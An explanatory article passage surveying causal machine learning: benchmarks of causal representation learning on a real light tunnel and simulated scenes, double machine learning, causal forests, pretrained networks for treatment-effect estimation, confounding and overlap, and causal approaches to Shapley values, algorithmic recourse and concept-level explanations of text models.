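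Gamella and colleagues also chose the causal model that generated the settings, so they could meet each method's assumptions about the hidden variables and the interventions. The only part they didn't control was the mixing function, which turns settings into images and readings. The test therefore can't show whether the methods' assumptions about causal structure hold in nature. Failure is more informative than success, because a method that can't separate five controls in a closed tube will probably struggle with a street scene, while one that can may have succeeded because the tunnel is simple.

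For comparison, the researchers built a simulator that produces noise-free images and sensor readings from the same settings. In the real tunnel, the lamp flickers 2,000 times a second, the sensors add their own noise, and the filter angles change the relative strength of these disturbances.

### What the three methods recovered

The researchers picked one method for each of three kinds of extra information: interventions, paired views and time series. The method for interventions, a contrastive one, learns to distinguish data sets from different environments. It received 60,000 images, 10,000 without an intervention and 10,000 for an intervention on each control. The time-series method, CITRIS, received a sequence in which the green light followed the red, the blue followed the green, and the second filter turned to make the image bluer. It also received labels showing which control, if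 any, the computer had intervened on at each step.

| Method and measure | Perfect score | Real tunnel | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: mean correlation with the true controls | 1 | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive: errors in the graph | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS: average R² for the matching control | 1 | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS: highest R² for a control that doesn't match | 0 | 0.620 | 0.636 |

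The mean correlation is calculated by pairing each learned variable with a different control, using the pairing that gives the best score. R² is the share of a control's variation that the learned variables can predict. For the graph, the researchers kept as many arrows as the true graph has, so each misplaced arrow counts twice, once as missing and once as false. The contrastive method therefore misplaced one arrow on the simulated data and nearly four on the real data. Its five training runs differed only in their random starting points, yet they gave very different graphs for the real tunnel.

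The multiview method is designed to recover what two views have in common. The images and the lamp's sensors share the three colours, while the images and an angle sensor share one filter angle. The method found the colours but not the angles. In one set of runs, it could predict between 70% and 88% of the variation in each colour, but only about 38% in each angle.

This is strange, because an angle sensor reports its angle almost directly. The network that processed the sensor readings learned the angle, but the one that processed the images did not. The method did better with the lamp's sensors, even though different colour settings can produce similar readings, which violates an assumption of the method's theory. Gamella and colleagues suspect that the images encode the angles in a way that is hard to learn without labels. The cosine formula makes this plausible because it depends only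 on the difference between the angles. Turning both filters together leaves the brightness unchanged, so the network has to infer the individual angles from subtler traces, perhaps reflections from the filter frames.

### Wrong assumptions or failed training?

The images contained the missing information. A small network trained on 5,000 images labelled with the true settings reached an R² of 0.976 on new images. The multiview method's image network reached 0.993 on the two angles when trained with labels, so its architecture could extract them.

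Gamella and colleagues separate two other explanations. In a misspecification failure, the data violate the method's assumptions, so even perfect training could lead to the wrong variables. In an optimisation failure, the assumptions hold but training does not reach the solution the theory describes. The simulator helps distinguish the two. The contrastive method did fairly well on simulated data and badly on real data, which suggests misspecification. The researchers attribute this to noise, because the method assumes that the mixing adds none. But the simulator also smooths out some fine reflections, so adding realistic noise to the simulated images would be a cleaner test of whether noise is the cause.

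The multiview method and CITRIS did about equally badly on both kinds of data, so noise can't be the main cause. Gamella and colleagues think misspecification and optimisation problems probably both contributed. They searched over training settings, repeated synthetic experiments from the original papers and asked the methods' inventors for help. The contrastive method's recovery score stayed below 0.37 in all 54 combinations they tried. For the other two methods, they could not rule out the choice of architecture or a shortage of data as causes.

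They later revised the paper after discussions with Francesco Locatello, one of the multiview method's inventors, and his colleagues. The erratum mainly clarifies when different settings produce different outputs and corrects a statement about R². The conclusion that the methods failed did not change.

The closest thing to a published reply is *The third pillar of causal analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which Locatello also co-wrote. It argues that the usual scores can mislead when the hidden variables affect one another. Suppose Z₂ = 3Z₁ + noise, where Z₁ and the noise each have variance 1. A representation that contains only Z₁ can still predict 90% of the variation in Z₂. Similarly, in the tunnel results, the representation meant to capture only the colours predicted 64% of the variation in the second filter's angle, more than the representation meant to capture that angle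 did.

Yao and colleagues propose checking whether a learned variable is still related to a true one when all the other true variables are held fixed. Their score measures how often the result differs from what the method's theory predicts. This correction matters most for scores that are too high, so it gives no reason to think that CITRIS, with an R² of 0.092, recovered the controls.

Later papers have used the tunnel for other purposes. *CIDER-FM* (2026) predicts how the red light affects a sensor, using already measured variables. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (2026) uses the tunnel to test prediction in a new environment. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) does the same, partly with images, but takes its image features from CLIP, a large pretrained network. None of these experiments tests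 whether the five controls can be recovered from the images, and no better result on that task seems to have appeared.

### Realistic scenes from a simulator

The light tunnel has real noise but very simple images. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) offers more complex images, but without real noise. It has 24 simulated scenes, with about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos of people in rooms, moving objects, robots and city traffic. Each scene has between 3 and 129 causal variables, and the simulator supplies their true values and causal graph.

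The researchers compared methods on three sets of still images, which show a ball on a slope, a cylinder compressing a spring and light bending as it passes through a material. These are the average scores:

| Method | Mean correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained with the true values | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient Change (compares environments) | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary contrastive learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
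| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism Sparsity (prefers few links between hidden variables) | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Here R² measures how well all the learned variables together predict the true ones. A high R² with a low mean correlation means the information is present but mixed across the learned variables. In the earlier two-sensor example, variables rotated by 45 degrees would have an R² of 1 and a mean correlation of 0.71. Mixing four independent factors in equal parts could lower the correlation to 0.5 without losing any information.

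Ordinary contrastive learning trains a network to recognise that two altered copies come from the same image, with no causal constraint. It had the highest R² of the methods trained without the true values, and a higher mean correlation than two of the three causal methods. The comparison is not quite fair to the causal methods, because the scenes did not meet all their assumptions. Sufficient Change needs at least 2n + 1 environments, where n is the number of hidden variables that change between environments, and the data had only four. The multiview method's guarantee is for recovering blocks of variables, not single ones.

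Chen and colleagues then generated 40,040 new images of the spring scene with enough environments, and Sufficient Change's mean correlation clearly improved. This supports the theory but also shows how much the method depends on information that ordinary image collections lack. Wrong information hurt the method's results more than missing information did. When the researchers gave Sufficient Change incorrect environment labels for the images of people, its R² fell to −6.8, far worse than always guessing the average value.

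Results were worse on videos, where five methods designed for time series reached mean correlations of 0.17 to 0.25 on falling objects and 0.19 to 0.25 on a robot scene. The simulated images also contain no sensor noise, a limitation Chen and colleagues acknowledge, so tests on them would not expose the weakness that the contrastive method showed in the tunnel. Guangyi Chen, the lead author, says in MBZUAI's *Causality meets reality* that the usefulness of these methods on complex real problems "has not been well tested".

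### The training task and the causal constraint

Several of the same researchers ran the comparison of training tasks mentioned in the previous section, *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026). Li and colleagues kept the causal constraint fixed and changed only the task. The constraint required the hidden variables to follow a distribution that depends on the environment or, for video, on the previous moments. These are the mean correlations for the main tasks:

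| Training task | Images of a ball (7 hidden variables) | Robot videos (57 hidden variables) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive learning | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Reconstruct the input | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Reconstruct the image from a corrupted copy | 0.57 | – |
| Predict the next frame | – | 0.24 |
| Assign the input to a learned cluster | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Fill in hidden parts of the input | 0.38 | 0.08 |

Contrastive learning did best on both the images and the videos. Filling in hidden parts of the input, a standard way to pretrain large networks, did worst on the images and tied for worst on the videos.

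The main experiment was not run without the causal constraint, so it can't show how much the constraint contributed. *CausalVerse* allows a rough comparison. On the ball images, ordinary contrastive learning had a mean correlation of only 0.29, against 0.62 with the constraint. The constraint may well explain part of that gap, but scores from the two papers can't safely be compared, because TDRL, the basic method for the robot videos, has an R² of 0.64 in *CausalVerse* and 0.82 in the later paper.

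Li and colleagues also argue that the need for a constraint should depend on how the hidden variables affect one another. If they do so only from one frame to the next, training a network to predict the next frame encourages it to keep information about all of them. If they also affect one another within a frame, as the position of an elbow limits that of a hand, the network can predict well from features that mix them. Such features are good enough for prediction, but working out what would happen after an intervention on the elbow requires a further constraint to separate the variables.

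### Can other researchers reproduce the results?

Gamella and colleagues often could not find public, documented and tested code, which influenced their choice of methods. Image preparation, network architecture and training procedure drastically affected some results. The contrastive method failed, for example, when the noise terms in the hidden variables' equations did not have a mean of zero.

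Some standard procedures also use information that nobody would have in a real application:

- The contrastive method's graph keeps the same number of arrows as the true graph.
- The multiview experiments specify in advance which learned variables the views share, although the method can also learn this.
- The original CITRIS experiments used the true hidden variables to choose among trained models. Gamella and colleagues left this step out as unrealistic, and scores they calculated during training gave no sign that this caused the failure.

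Researchers also tend to test new methods on data they made themselves. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports recovering a graph of four hidden variables exactly from 10,000 images of balls and a seesaw. The researchers generated the images with their own renderer and reduced each one to 256 black or white pixels before fitting the model. A test like this can confirm that an algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but it gives a biologist little evidence about whether the algorithm will work on microscope images. Gamella and colleagues see a conflict of interest when a method's inventors validate it only on their own synthetic data. They also argue that theory is no longer the field's only bottleneck, because someone has to turn the existing theorems into reliable software.

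### Have these methods improved a practical result?

Yao and colleagues list uses in climate physics, ecology, psychometrics and biomedicine as signs of the field's potential. These uses are hard to judge because real data rarely include the true values of the hidden variables. To show convincingly that a causal method is an improvement, researchers would need to compare it with a good non-causal method on the same data and check the results independently. They could do this with an experiment held back from training, as the gene-knockdown benchmarks do.

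The arbitrary scale of a recovered variable also limits its uses. If a network's output is an unknown increasing function of an animal's activity, and a treatment raises that output from 2 to 4, we know that activity increased but not by how much. Yao and colleagues explain that estimating an average effect therefore requires direct measurements of the treatment and the outcome, or other information.

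Adjusting for a confounder places fewer requirements on the representation. If the hospital in the earlier example had coded its mild and severe cases as 3 and 7 instead of 0 and 1, the adjustment formula would have compared the same groups and given the same answer. Several confounders can also stay mixed together, as long as the representation preserves all the information about them. Extracting confounders from scans or written notes is therefore a more realistic use of these methods than measuring an effect on a recovered variable.

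Alimisis and Diou (2025), in *Learning Robust Intervention Representations with Delta Embeddings*, report a gain on real images for a different task, recognising an action from pictures taken before and after it. Their network converts both pictures into lists of numbers and subtracts one list from the other. Training encourages the difference to have few non-zero entries and to be similar for the same action, so the difference for opening a door should resemble the one for opening a box. They report clearly better accuracy than earlier methods in tests with new objects or new combinations of actions and objects, including on scenes from real kitchens.

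The method draws on the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis but also relies on action labels and a large pretrained vision network. The tests measure only whether it classifies actions correctly, so they don't show whether the numbers it computes correspond to causal variables. The causal assumption may therefore have improved the predictions without the network recovering the variables behind the images.

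## Do estimates of cause and effect get easier with more data and larger models?

A hospital may want to use a table of past patients to estimate how much one drug changes recovery. Like many practical questions, this doesn't require a full causal graph or variables recovered from pixels. Larger data sets and better models help because they let researchers account for many recorded differences between treated and untreated patients, but they can't correct for differences that nobody recorded.

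Researchers usually estimate one of two quantities. The average treatment effect is the average difference between people's outcomes with and without the treatment. The conditional average treatment effect is the same difference among people with particular characteristics, or covariates, such as age and disease severity. Both are identifiable with the adjustment formula if the data record every common cause of treatment and outcome, and if they include both treated and untreated patients of every kind, a condition called overlap.

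### Double machine learning

With dozens of covariates, researchers can't compare patients group by group, so they use models to predict what the covariates explain. The errors of those models can then distort the estimated effect. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016) introduced a method that limits this distortion. In its simplest form, it assumes

outcome = θ × treatment + g(covariates) + noise

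where θ is the effect and g can be any function. The method has five steps:

1. Split the records at random into, say, five parts.
2. Set one part aside. On the other four, train one model to predict the treatment from the covariates and another to predict the outcome from the covariates.
3. Apply both models to the part set aside and subtract their predictions from the actual values. The differences are called residuals.
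4. Repeat until every part has had its turn.
5. Regress the outcome residuals on the treatment residuals. The slope is the estimate of θ.

The last step compares each patient with similar patients and tests whether those who got more of the drug than usual also had better outcomes than usual.

A small example shows why moderate prediction errors do little harm. Let the covariate X and both noise terms have variance 1, and let the true effect be 1:

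treatment = X + noise₁

outcome = treatment + X + noise₂

Regressing the outcome on the treatment alone gives 1.5. The best predictions are X for the treatment and 2X for the outcome, but machine-learning models often shrink their predictions to avoid fitting noise. Suppose both predictions are 10% too small. The treatment residual then still contains 0.1X and the outcome residual 0.2X. Double machine learning regresses the outcome residual on the treatment residual, which gives (1 + 0.1 × 0.2)/(1 + 0.1²), or about 1.01. Suppose an analyst instead estimated only X's direct contribution to the outcome, also 10% too small, subtracted it and regressed the remainder on the treatment itself. This would give 1.05. Reducing the shrinkage to 5% halves the analyst's error but cuts the error of double machine learning to a quarter, because that error depends on products of the two models' errors.

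*An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual accuracy benchmark, that prediction errors should shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of records. For 10,000 records that is about 0.1, and the product of two such errors is 0.01, about the size of ordinary sampling error. No known method achieves this rate for an arbitrary function of many covariates, so guaranteeing it requires some simplifying structure, such as only a few covariates having much influence.

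Splitting the sample solves a different problem, overfitting. A flexible model partly memorises the noise in its training records, so its errors on those records are related to the noise in the final regression. Predicting only records the model was not trained on removes this relationship.

Ahrens and colleagues tested both parts of the method on 10,000 simulated data sets based on 9,915 American households. In the simulation, eligibility for a retirement savings plan raised a household's financial assets by about $6,889 on average. Since eligibility is a yes-or-no treatment, they used a version of the method that predicts each household's assets with and without eligibility and averages the difference. It then corrects that average using the prediction errors, weighting each household by the inverse of the probability of its actual eligibility status.

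| Method | Average bias | 95% intervals containing the true effect |
|---|---|---|
| Double machine learning | $47 | 94.5% |
| The same without sample splitting | $142 | 91.1% |
| Outcome predictions alone, with splitting | $595 | 83.4% |
| Weighting alone, with splitting | $756 | 85.1% |

Even with a large sample, the choice of predictive model can change the estimate. Ahrens and colleagues used 258,352 observations from Amazon's online job marketplace to estimate how pay affects the time a job takes to fill. Across 12 models, the estimates ranged from −3.9 to 2.1, meaning that 1% more pay would shorten the wait by 3.9% at one extreme and lengthen it by 2.1% at the other. Both extremes came from neural networks that predicted waiting times badly, and their standard errors were above 3, so neither estimate clearly differed from zero. Better prediction narrowed the range of estimates in this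 case. Three boosted-tree models, which explained about 85% of the variation in waiting times and 74% of the variation in pay, gave estimates between −0.04 and −0.06.

### Causal forests

A drug can help some patients and harm others, and its average effect can hide this. Causal forests, which Stefan Wager and Susan Athey developed, estimate how the effect varies with the covariates. Each tree in the forest splits the records to make the treatment's effect differ as much as possible between branches, whereas an ordinary decision tree splits them to make the outcomes within each branch similar. A causal tree uses one half of its records to choose the splits and the other half to estimate the effects, so noise in the first half doesn't carry over into the estimates. To estimate the effect for a new patient, the forest compares treated and untreated past patients, giving the most weight to those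 who often fall in the same branch as the new patient.

### Pretrained networks for estimating effects

Double machine learning and causal forests fit new models to every data set. Since 2025, researchers have also trained networks on simulated systems to estimate effects, much as others have trained networks to output graphs. These are called prior-data fitted networks, and the "prior" is the collection of simulations. They estimate the effect from a new table without further training.

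*CausalPFN* (Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues, 2025) trains a network on examples made from real and synthetic tables. Some columns serve as covariates, and two others serve as the expected outcomes with and without treatment. A random function of the covariates sets each row's probability of treatment, and each row shows only the outcome that matches whether it was treated. The network learns to estimate both expected outcomes from the table.

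They compared it with older methods on 310 data sets with known effects. These are average ranks, where lower is better:

| Method | Conditional effects | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 2.30 | 4.45 |
| T-learner (separate models for treated and untreated) | 3.57 | 4.31 |
| Inverse probability weighting | – | 4.41 |
| Generalized random forest (a causal forest) | 8.82 | 8.02 |
| Double machine learning with forests | 9.83 | 9.60 |

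CausalPFN clearly leads on conditional effects, but simple weighting does equally well on the average effect. The ranks depend heavily on a few sources, since 200 of the 310 data sets are versions of one job-training study and 100 more come from one other benchmark. On the remaining ten, from a 2016 competition, five of the older methods had smaller errors than CausalPFN, as did TabPFN, a network pretrained for ordinary prediction on tables.

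More data did not always help CausalPFN. In tests by Balazadeh and colleagues, it had the best average score on marketing data with samples of about 50,000 rows, but it performed worse on full tables of around a million. This problem is common in networks that have to read a whole table at once. CausalPFN was also severely overconfident on simulated systems unlike its training examples, though recalibrating it with the observed outcomes corrected this in these tests.

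In CausalPFN's training data, treatment depends only on recorded covariates and chance, so there are no hidden confounders. *Do-PFN* (Robertson, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) allows hidden confounders in its simulations. Its network has only 7.3 million parameters and learns to predict the results of simulated interventions from observational records. On six kinds of small causal graph, it did about as well as methods that were given the true graph. In one of the six, a hidden confounder made the effect unidentifiable, and the network appropriately gave a wide range of possible outcomes. But the width of that range depends on the simulations, so it may be too narrow if real confounders are stronger than the simulated ones.

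*Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026) points out that these networks differ mainly in the causal structures they assume. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) shows what happens when an assumption fails. It compares the networks in two situations. In the first, the table includes the confounders. In the second, a confounder is hidden, but the treatment works entirely through a recorded intermediate step, as smoking might cause cancer through tar in the lungs. The effect is then identifiable by combining the treatment's effect on the intermediate step with that step's effect on the outcome. The figures are errors in the default setting:

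| Method | Recorded confounders | Hidden confounder, recorded intermediate step |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN with a standard effect estimator | 0.143 | – |
| CausalPFN | 0.208 | 0.485 |
| CausalFM | 0.233 | 0.551 |
| Do-PFN | 0.360 | 0.368 |
| Neural network with the correct formula for the second situation | – | 0.227 |

TabPFN's lead over CausalPFN is about the size of the reported uncertainty, so it may not be real. The difference in the second column is larger and favours the method whose designers knew which formula applied. *Use What You Know* (2026) accordingly lets users supply part of the causal graph to the network.

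The theory behind these networks is also less developed than that of double machine learning. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) warns that the training simulations can bias an estimate when the real system differs from them. According to *Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference* (2026), earlier papers proved at best that the estimates approach the true value as the amount of data grows without limit, a result that does not provide a standard error for a finite dataset.

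### Why a hidden confounder does not average out

Suppose a drug raises a health score by 1 point. A hidden condition also raises the score by 1 point, and it is 30 percentage points more common among treated patients than among untreated patients with the same covariates. The expected estimate is then 1.3, whatever the sample size:

| Records | Standard error | Typical 95% interval | Chance that the interval contains the true effect |
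|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.68 to 1.92 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.10 to 1.50 | 15% |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 1.28 to 1.32 | Practically zero |

With more records, the interval becomes more misleading. A larger model with the same covariates would also approach 1.3.

In a sensitivity analysis, researchers calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change their conclusion. For a yes-or-no confounder, the simplest version is

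bias = (confounder's effect on the outcome) × (difference in its frequency between treated and untreated)

In the earlier hospital example, severe illness was 60 percentage points more common among treated patients and lowered recovery by 45 points on average. Together, these differences shifted the estimate by 27 points (0.60 × 45), so a drug that raised recovery by 15 points appeared to lower it by 12. An analyst without data on severity couldn't know these numbers, but could calculate that a condition 30 points more common among treated patients that lowered recovery by 40 points would fully explain the apparent 12-point harm. A doctor who knows that the sickest patients usually get the drug would find that plausible.

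A sensitivity analysis can also strengthen a conclusion. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues considered whether a hidden trait could explain why smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. To explain the whole difference, the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and a trait so strongly linked to smoking would be hard to miss.

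### More covariates, fewer comparable people

Recording more about each patient makes a hidden confounder less likely, but it can also make comparable patients harder to find. Suppose each covariate raises or lowers the log-odds of treatment, log(p/(1 − p)), by 0.5. Both directions are equally common, and the covariates are independent:

| Covariates | Lowest probability of treatment | People with a probability below 5% or above 95% |
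|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.6% | None |
| 10 | 0.67% | 11% |
| 20 | 0.0045% | 26% |
| 40 | 0.0000002% | 43% |

With 20 covariates, a person for whom every covariate lowers the odds of treatment has log-odds of −10, which is a treatment probability of about 0.00005. Only one person in a million has this combination, so it would take about 23 billion records to expect a single treated case. Any estimate for such people has to extrapolate from less similar people. Inverse probability weighting would count that one treated case about 22,000 times.

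Researchers can exclude people whose probability of treatment, p, is close to 0 or 1, but the result then applies only to those who remain. The residual regression in double machine learning keeps everyone but weights each kind of person in proportion to p(1 − p), so if effects vary, the estimate still mainly describes people with intermediate probabilities.

Removing covariates restores overlap but may bring back confounding. It is safe to remove a covariate that influences the treatment and has no other connection to the outcome, since adjusting for it reduces overlap without removing bias. Variables that the treatment changes should usually be left out too. If a drug works by lowering blood pressure, adjusting for blood pressure measured after treatment hides the benefit. Predictive accuracy is a poor guide to these choices, because both kinds of variable may improve predictions.

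### Checking an estimate

Researchers can use new observational records to check whether a predictor is accurate, but not whether an effect estimate is. The boosted-tree models predicted well on the job data, but this does not show that the job descriptions captured every common cause of pay and waiting time. *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (2026) calls it unclear whether recent gains in prediction on tabular data lead to better effect estimates.

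Tests on simulated outcomes can measure a method's error exactly, but only for the kinds of confounding included in the simulation. The marketing data used to test CausalPFN came from real randomised trials, which have no confounding to remove. Tests on these data show how well a method identifies the customers who respond most to an advertisement, but not whether it can correct for bias in who was treated.

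A more demanding test compares an observational estimate with a randomised trial of the same treatment. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde took a trial of a job-training programme and replaced its control group with people from national surveys. Standard methods often failed to reproduce the trial's result. CausalPFN got good results on benchmark data drawn from these survey comparisons, but the effects in that data were simulated, so the results don't show that it would pass LaLonde's original test.

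When there is no trial, researchers can check a comparison by estimating an effect that should be zero. Ahrens and colleagues studied how hospital admission affects medical spending in 656 American households. They found large increases just after admission and no statistically significant effects before it, as one would expect if the comparison were fair. But one pre-admission estimate, based on only 163 treated and 65 untreated households, was −$1,492 with a standard error of $2,223, so the check would probably not have detected a bias of $2,000.

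## Can causal methods explain why a model made a particular prediction?

The causes of a model's prediction should be easier to establish than the causes of a patient's recovery, because anyone with access to the model can change one input and run it again, while nobody can rerun the illness without the drug. However, people who ask for an explanation often want to know what would happen if they changed something in their lives, rather than just a model input. Answering that requires a causal model of the world, and errors in that model lead to wrong advice. For text models, simple comparisons have often predicted the effect of a change better than purpose-built explanation methods.

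### Credit for an input the model ignores

Shapley values, which come from game theory, are a popular way to divide a prediction among a model's inputs. The calculation starts from the model's average output and reveals the inputs one at a time. Each input gets credit for how much revealing it changes the expected output, averaged over every possible order:

credit for input j = average over orders of [v(S and j) − v(S)]

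Here S is the set of inputs that come before j, and v(S) is the expected output when only those inputs are known. Calculating v(S) requires filling in the unknown inputs. Conditional Shapley values draw them from cases that match the known inputs, while interventional Shapley values draw them from all cases.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a model that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. Both inputs are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they always coincide. These are the expected outputs for a case in which both are 1:

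| Known inputs | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The output is 0.5 above average. If x₁ comes first, it gets the full 0.5 under either method. If x₂ comes first, the conditional method gives x₂ the full 0.5, because knowing that x₂ is 1 reveals that x₁ is 1 too. After averaging over the two orders, the conditional method gives each input 0.25, while the interventional method gives x₁ 0.5 and x₂ nothing.

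Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional answer is the right way to explain a model. They distinguish a person's features from the numbers the program receives. The features may affect one another in unknown ways, but only the numbers determine the output. Setting some numbers and letting the rest vary as usual is an intervention on the program, so this method needs no causal graph of the world.

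*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a weakness of the interventional method. The method runs the model on inputs unlike its training data, such as x₁ = 1 with x₂ = 0. With medical data, it could create a record of a pregnant 90-year-old, and the model's output for that record might be arbitrary. The conditional method avoids impossible cases but needs a model of how all the features relate, which can be wrong.

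Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice should depend on the purpose. For a lending model, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and reset them to the average in that order, one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional credit is its weight times its distance from the average, and resetting the feature changes the output by exactly that amount.

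To argue for conditional values, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. A sparse linear model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest, which may include the real cause. Conditional values spread credit across the group, so ranking genes by these values found more of the 40. A biologist could use such a ranking to choose genes for experiments, but not as evidence of causation, because a gene with no effect also gets credit if it is correlated with one that has an effect. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) objects more generally that conditional averaging introduces causal effects that do not exist.

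Conditional values can also help expose a proxy. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict five-year mortality without body mass index, but the conditional method still assigned importance to body mass index because it correlates with inputs such as waist circumference. An auditor could look for the same pattern with a sensitive feature that a company had deliberately left out, although a simple check of correlations might find it too.

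*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third version, which uses the causal graph of the features and counts indirect contributions. If x₂ causes x₁ in the world, setting x₂ to 1 also sets x₁ to 1, so x₂ gets half the credit. If x₁ causes x₂, or a confounder causes both, x₂ gets none. The data alone can't show which graph is right. All these versions look alike in a chart, so *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that every paper name the one it computes.

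### Advice for a refused applicant

Credit scores for inputs don't tell a refused loan applicant what to do next. A counterfactual explanation comes closer, because it gives the most similar input that the model would have accepted:

minimise distance(x′, x), where the model must accept x′

Suppose the bank's model requires income plus savings of at least 10, and the applicant's actual data, x, is an income of 6 and savings of 2. If the applicant can change only their income, the explanation is that it has to rise by 2.

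That treats savings as fixed. Suppose instead that each unit of income adds half a unit of savings:

savings = 0.5 × income + noise

Income alone would predict savings of 3, but the applicant has 2, so the noise is −1. If income rises by 1.33 to 7.33 and the noise stays the same, savings rise to 2.67 and the total reaches the required 10.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) argue in *Algorithmic Recourse* that advice should take this form, an intervention whose effects spread to other features. Ignoring those effects made the advice in the example too demanding, but it can also make advice fail. If the better-paid job is in an expensive city, each extra unit of income might reduce savings by half a unit, and a rise of 2 would bring the total only to 9. Karimi et al. prove that advice read directly from a counterfactual explanation is generally reliable only when the features a person changes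 do not affect any others.

### When the causal model is wrong

Advice based on a wrong causal model can fail where advice that ignores causation would have worked. Suppose income has no effect on savings, and the two are correlated only because family wealth raises both. An analyst who mistakes the correlation for an effect would recommend raising income by 1.33. The applicant's total would then reach only 9.33, and the bank would refuse again. The simpler advice, to raise income by 2, would have succeeded.

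Even with the right causal graph, advice about which features to change is not guaranteed to work. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that when the changed features affect other features, such a guarantee is in general impossible without knowing the true equations, whatever the amount or type of data. Advice for one person depends on a counterfactual, which even a perfect experiment may not determine, as in the drug trial.

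They also measured the damage on simulated loan applicants with seven features, including education, income and savings. Every method had the correct graph but used different equations. The table shows how often the advice worked for three kinds of lending model, and the average size of the recommended change for the first:

| Equations behind the advice | Linear model | Neural network | Random forest | Size of change (linear model) |
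|---|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15.8 |
| Straight lines fitted to data | 19% | 80% | 94% | 15.4 |
| Flexible curves fitted to data | 41% | 87% | 92% | 15.6 |
| Many possible curves, with a safety margin | 100% | 100% | 100% | 18.0 |
| Average effect on similar people, with a safety margin | 94% | 95% | 100% | 23.7 |

The advice that requires the least effort brings the applicant exactly to the approval threshold, so even a slight overestimate of an indirect effect makes it fail. Adding a safety margin prevents most failures but requires more effort from the applicant, between 14% and 50% more in the last column.

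This experiment did not test the effect of a wrong graph, which could do more harm than wrong equations. Six years later, *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) still assumes a known structural causal model and leaves uncertainty about the graph to future work. Discovery algorithms are too unreliable to supply the graph on their own, so a lender would have to rely mostly on expert judgement.

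### Changing the prediction without changing the outcome

If a model diagnoses flu partly from coughing, taking cough syrup lowers the predicted risk but doesn't cure the flu. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) therefore proposes recommending only actions that improve the real outcome as well as the prediction. A loan applicant, for example, would be told only about actions that also make them more likely to repay. Checking whether an action does this also requires the causal graph.

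The paper also advises organisations to collect data on causes of the outcome. If a model could predict accurately from causes alone, an explanation of the model would largely match good advice about how to act in the world. However, Nastl and Hardt's results suggest that restricting a model to causes would usually make it less accurate.

### Necessary and sufficient causes

Explanations can also measure how necessary a feature was for an output and how sufficient it was to produce it. Suppose a bank's model approves applicants who have either a guarantor or both a steady job and savings. Half of applicants have a steady job, half have savings and a fifth have a guarantor, all independently.

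| Feature | Necessity: approved applicants with the feature whom the model would refuse without it | Sufficiency: refused applicants without the feature whom the model would approve with it |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | 75% | 100% |
| Steady job | 67% | 50% |

A guarantor is always enough to get the loan, but a quarter of the people who have one would get it anyway. A job helps a refused applicant only if they already have savings.

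Even a perfect trial could not determine how often the drug in the hospital example would have been sufficient for recovery. For a model, one can calculate sufficiency by changing the input and running the model again. Gultchin (2023), in *Causal and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, uses necessity and sufficiency to unify existing explanation methods, and gives an algorithm based on them. The numbers still depend on which applicants one includes. For example, if every applicant had savings, a job would be sufficient in every case.

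### Changing one concept in a text

People usually want to know how a concept affected a language model's prediction, rather than how much each input word contributed. For example, an employer might ask whether a candidate's gender affected a score. Answering this causally requires someone to write a second version of the text in which the candidate's gender is different.

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) tests explanation methods on restaurant reviews. Crowdworkers edited 2,299 original reviews, changing the opinion on one concept (food, service, ambiance or noise) and keeping everything else the same, which brought the total to 15,089 texts. The difference between a model's outputs on two versions of a review is the effect of the changed concept on the model. An explanation method has to estimate that difference without seeing the rewritten review.

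The data also show that effects on a model can differ from effects on people. Changing the service from bad to good raised human readers' star ratings by an average of 0.98, but raised the ratings predicted by BERT, an early language model, by 1.42.

As a baseline, Abraham and colleagues found a different review with the desired combination of opinions and compared the model's output on it with the output on the original review. This baseline beat almost all the specialised methods. One method, which removes a concept from the network's internal state, tied with it on one of three measures. The baseline had some advantage because it used predicted labels for all four aspects, which several of the specialised methods did not.

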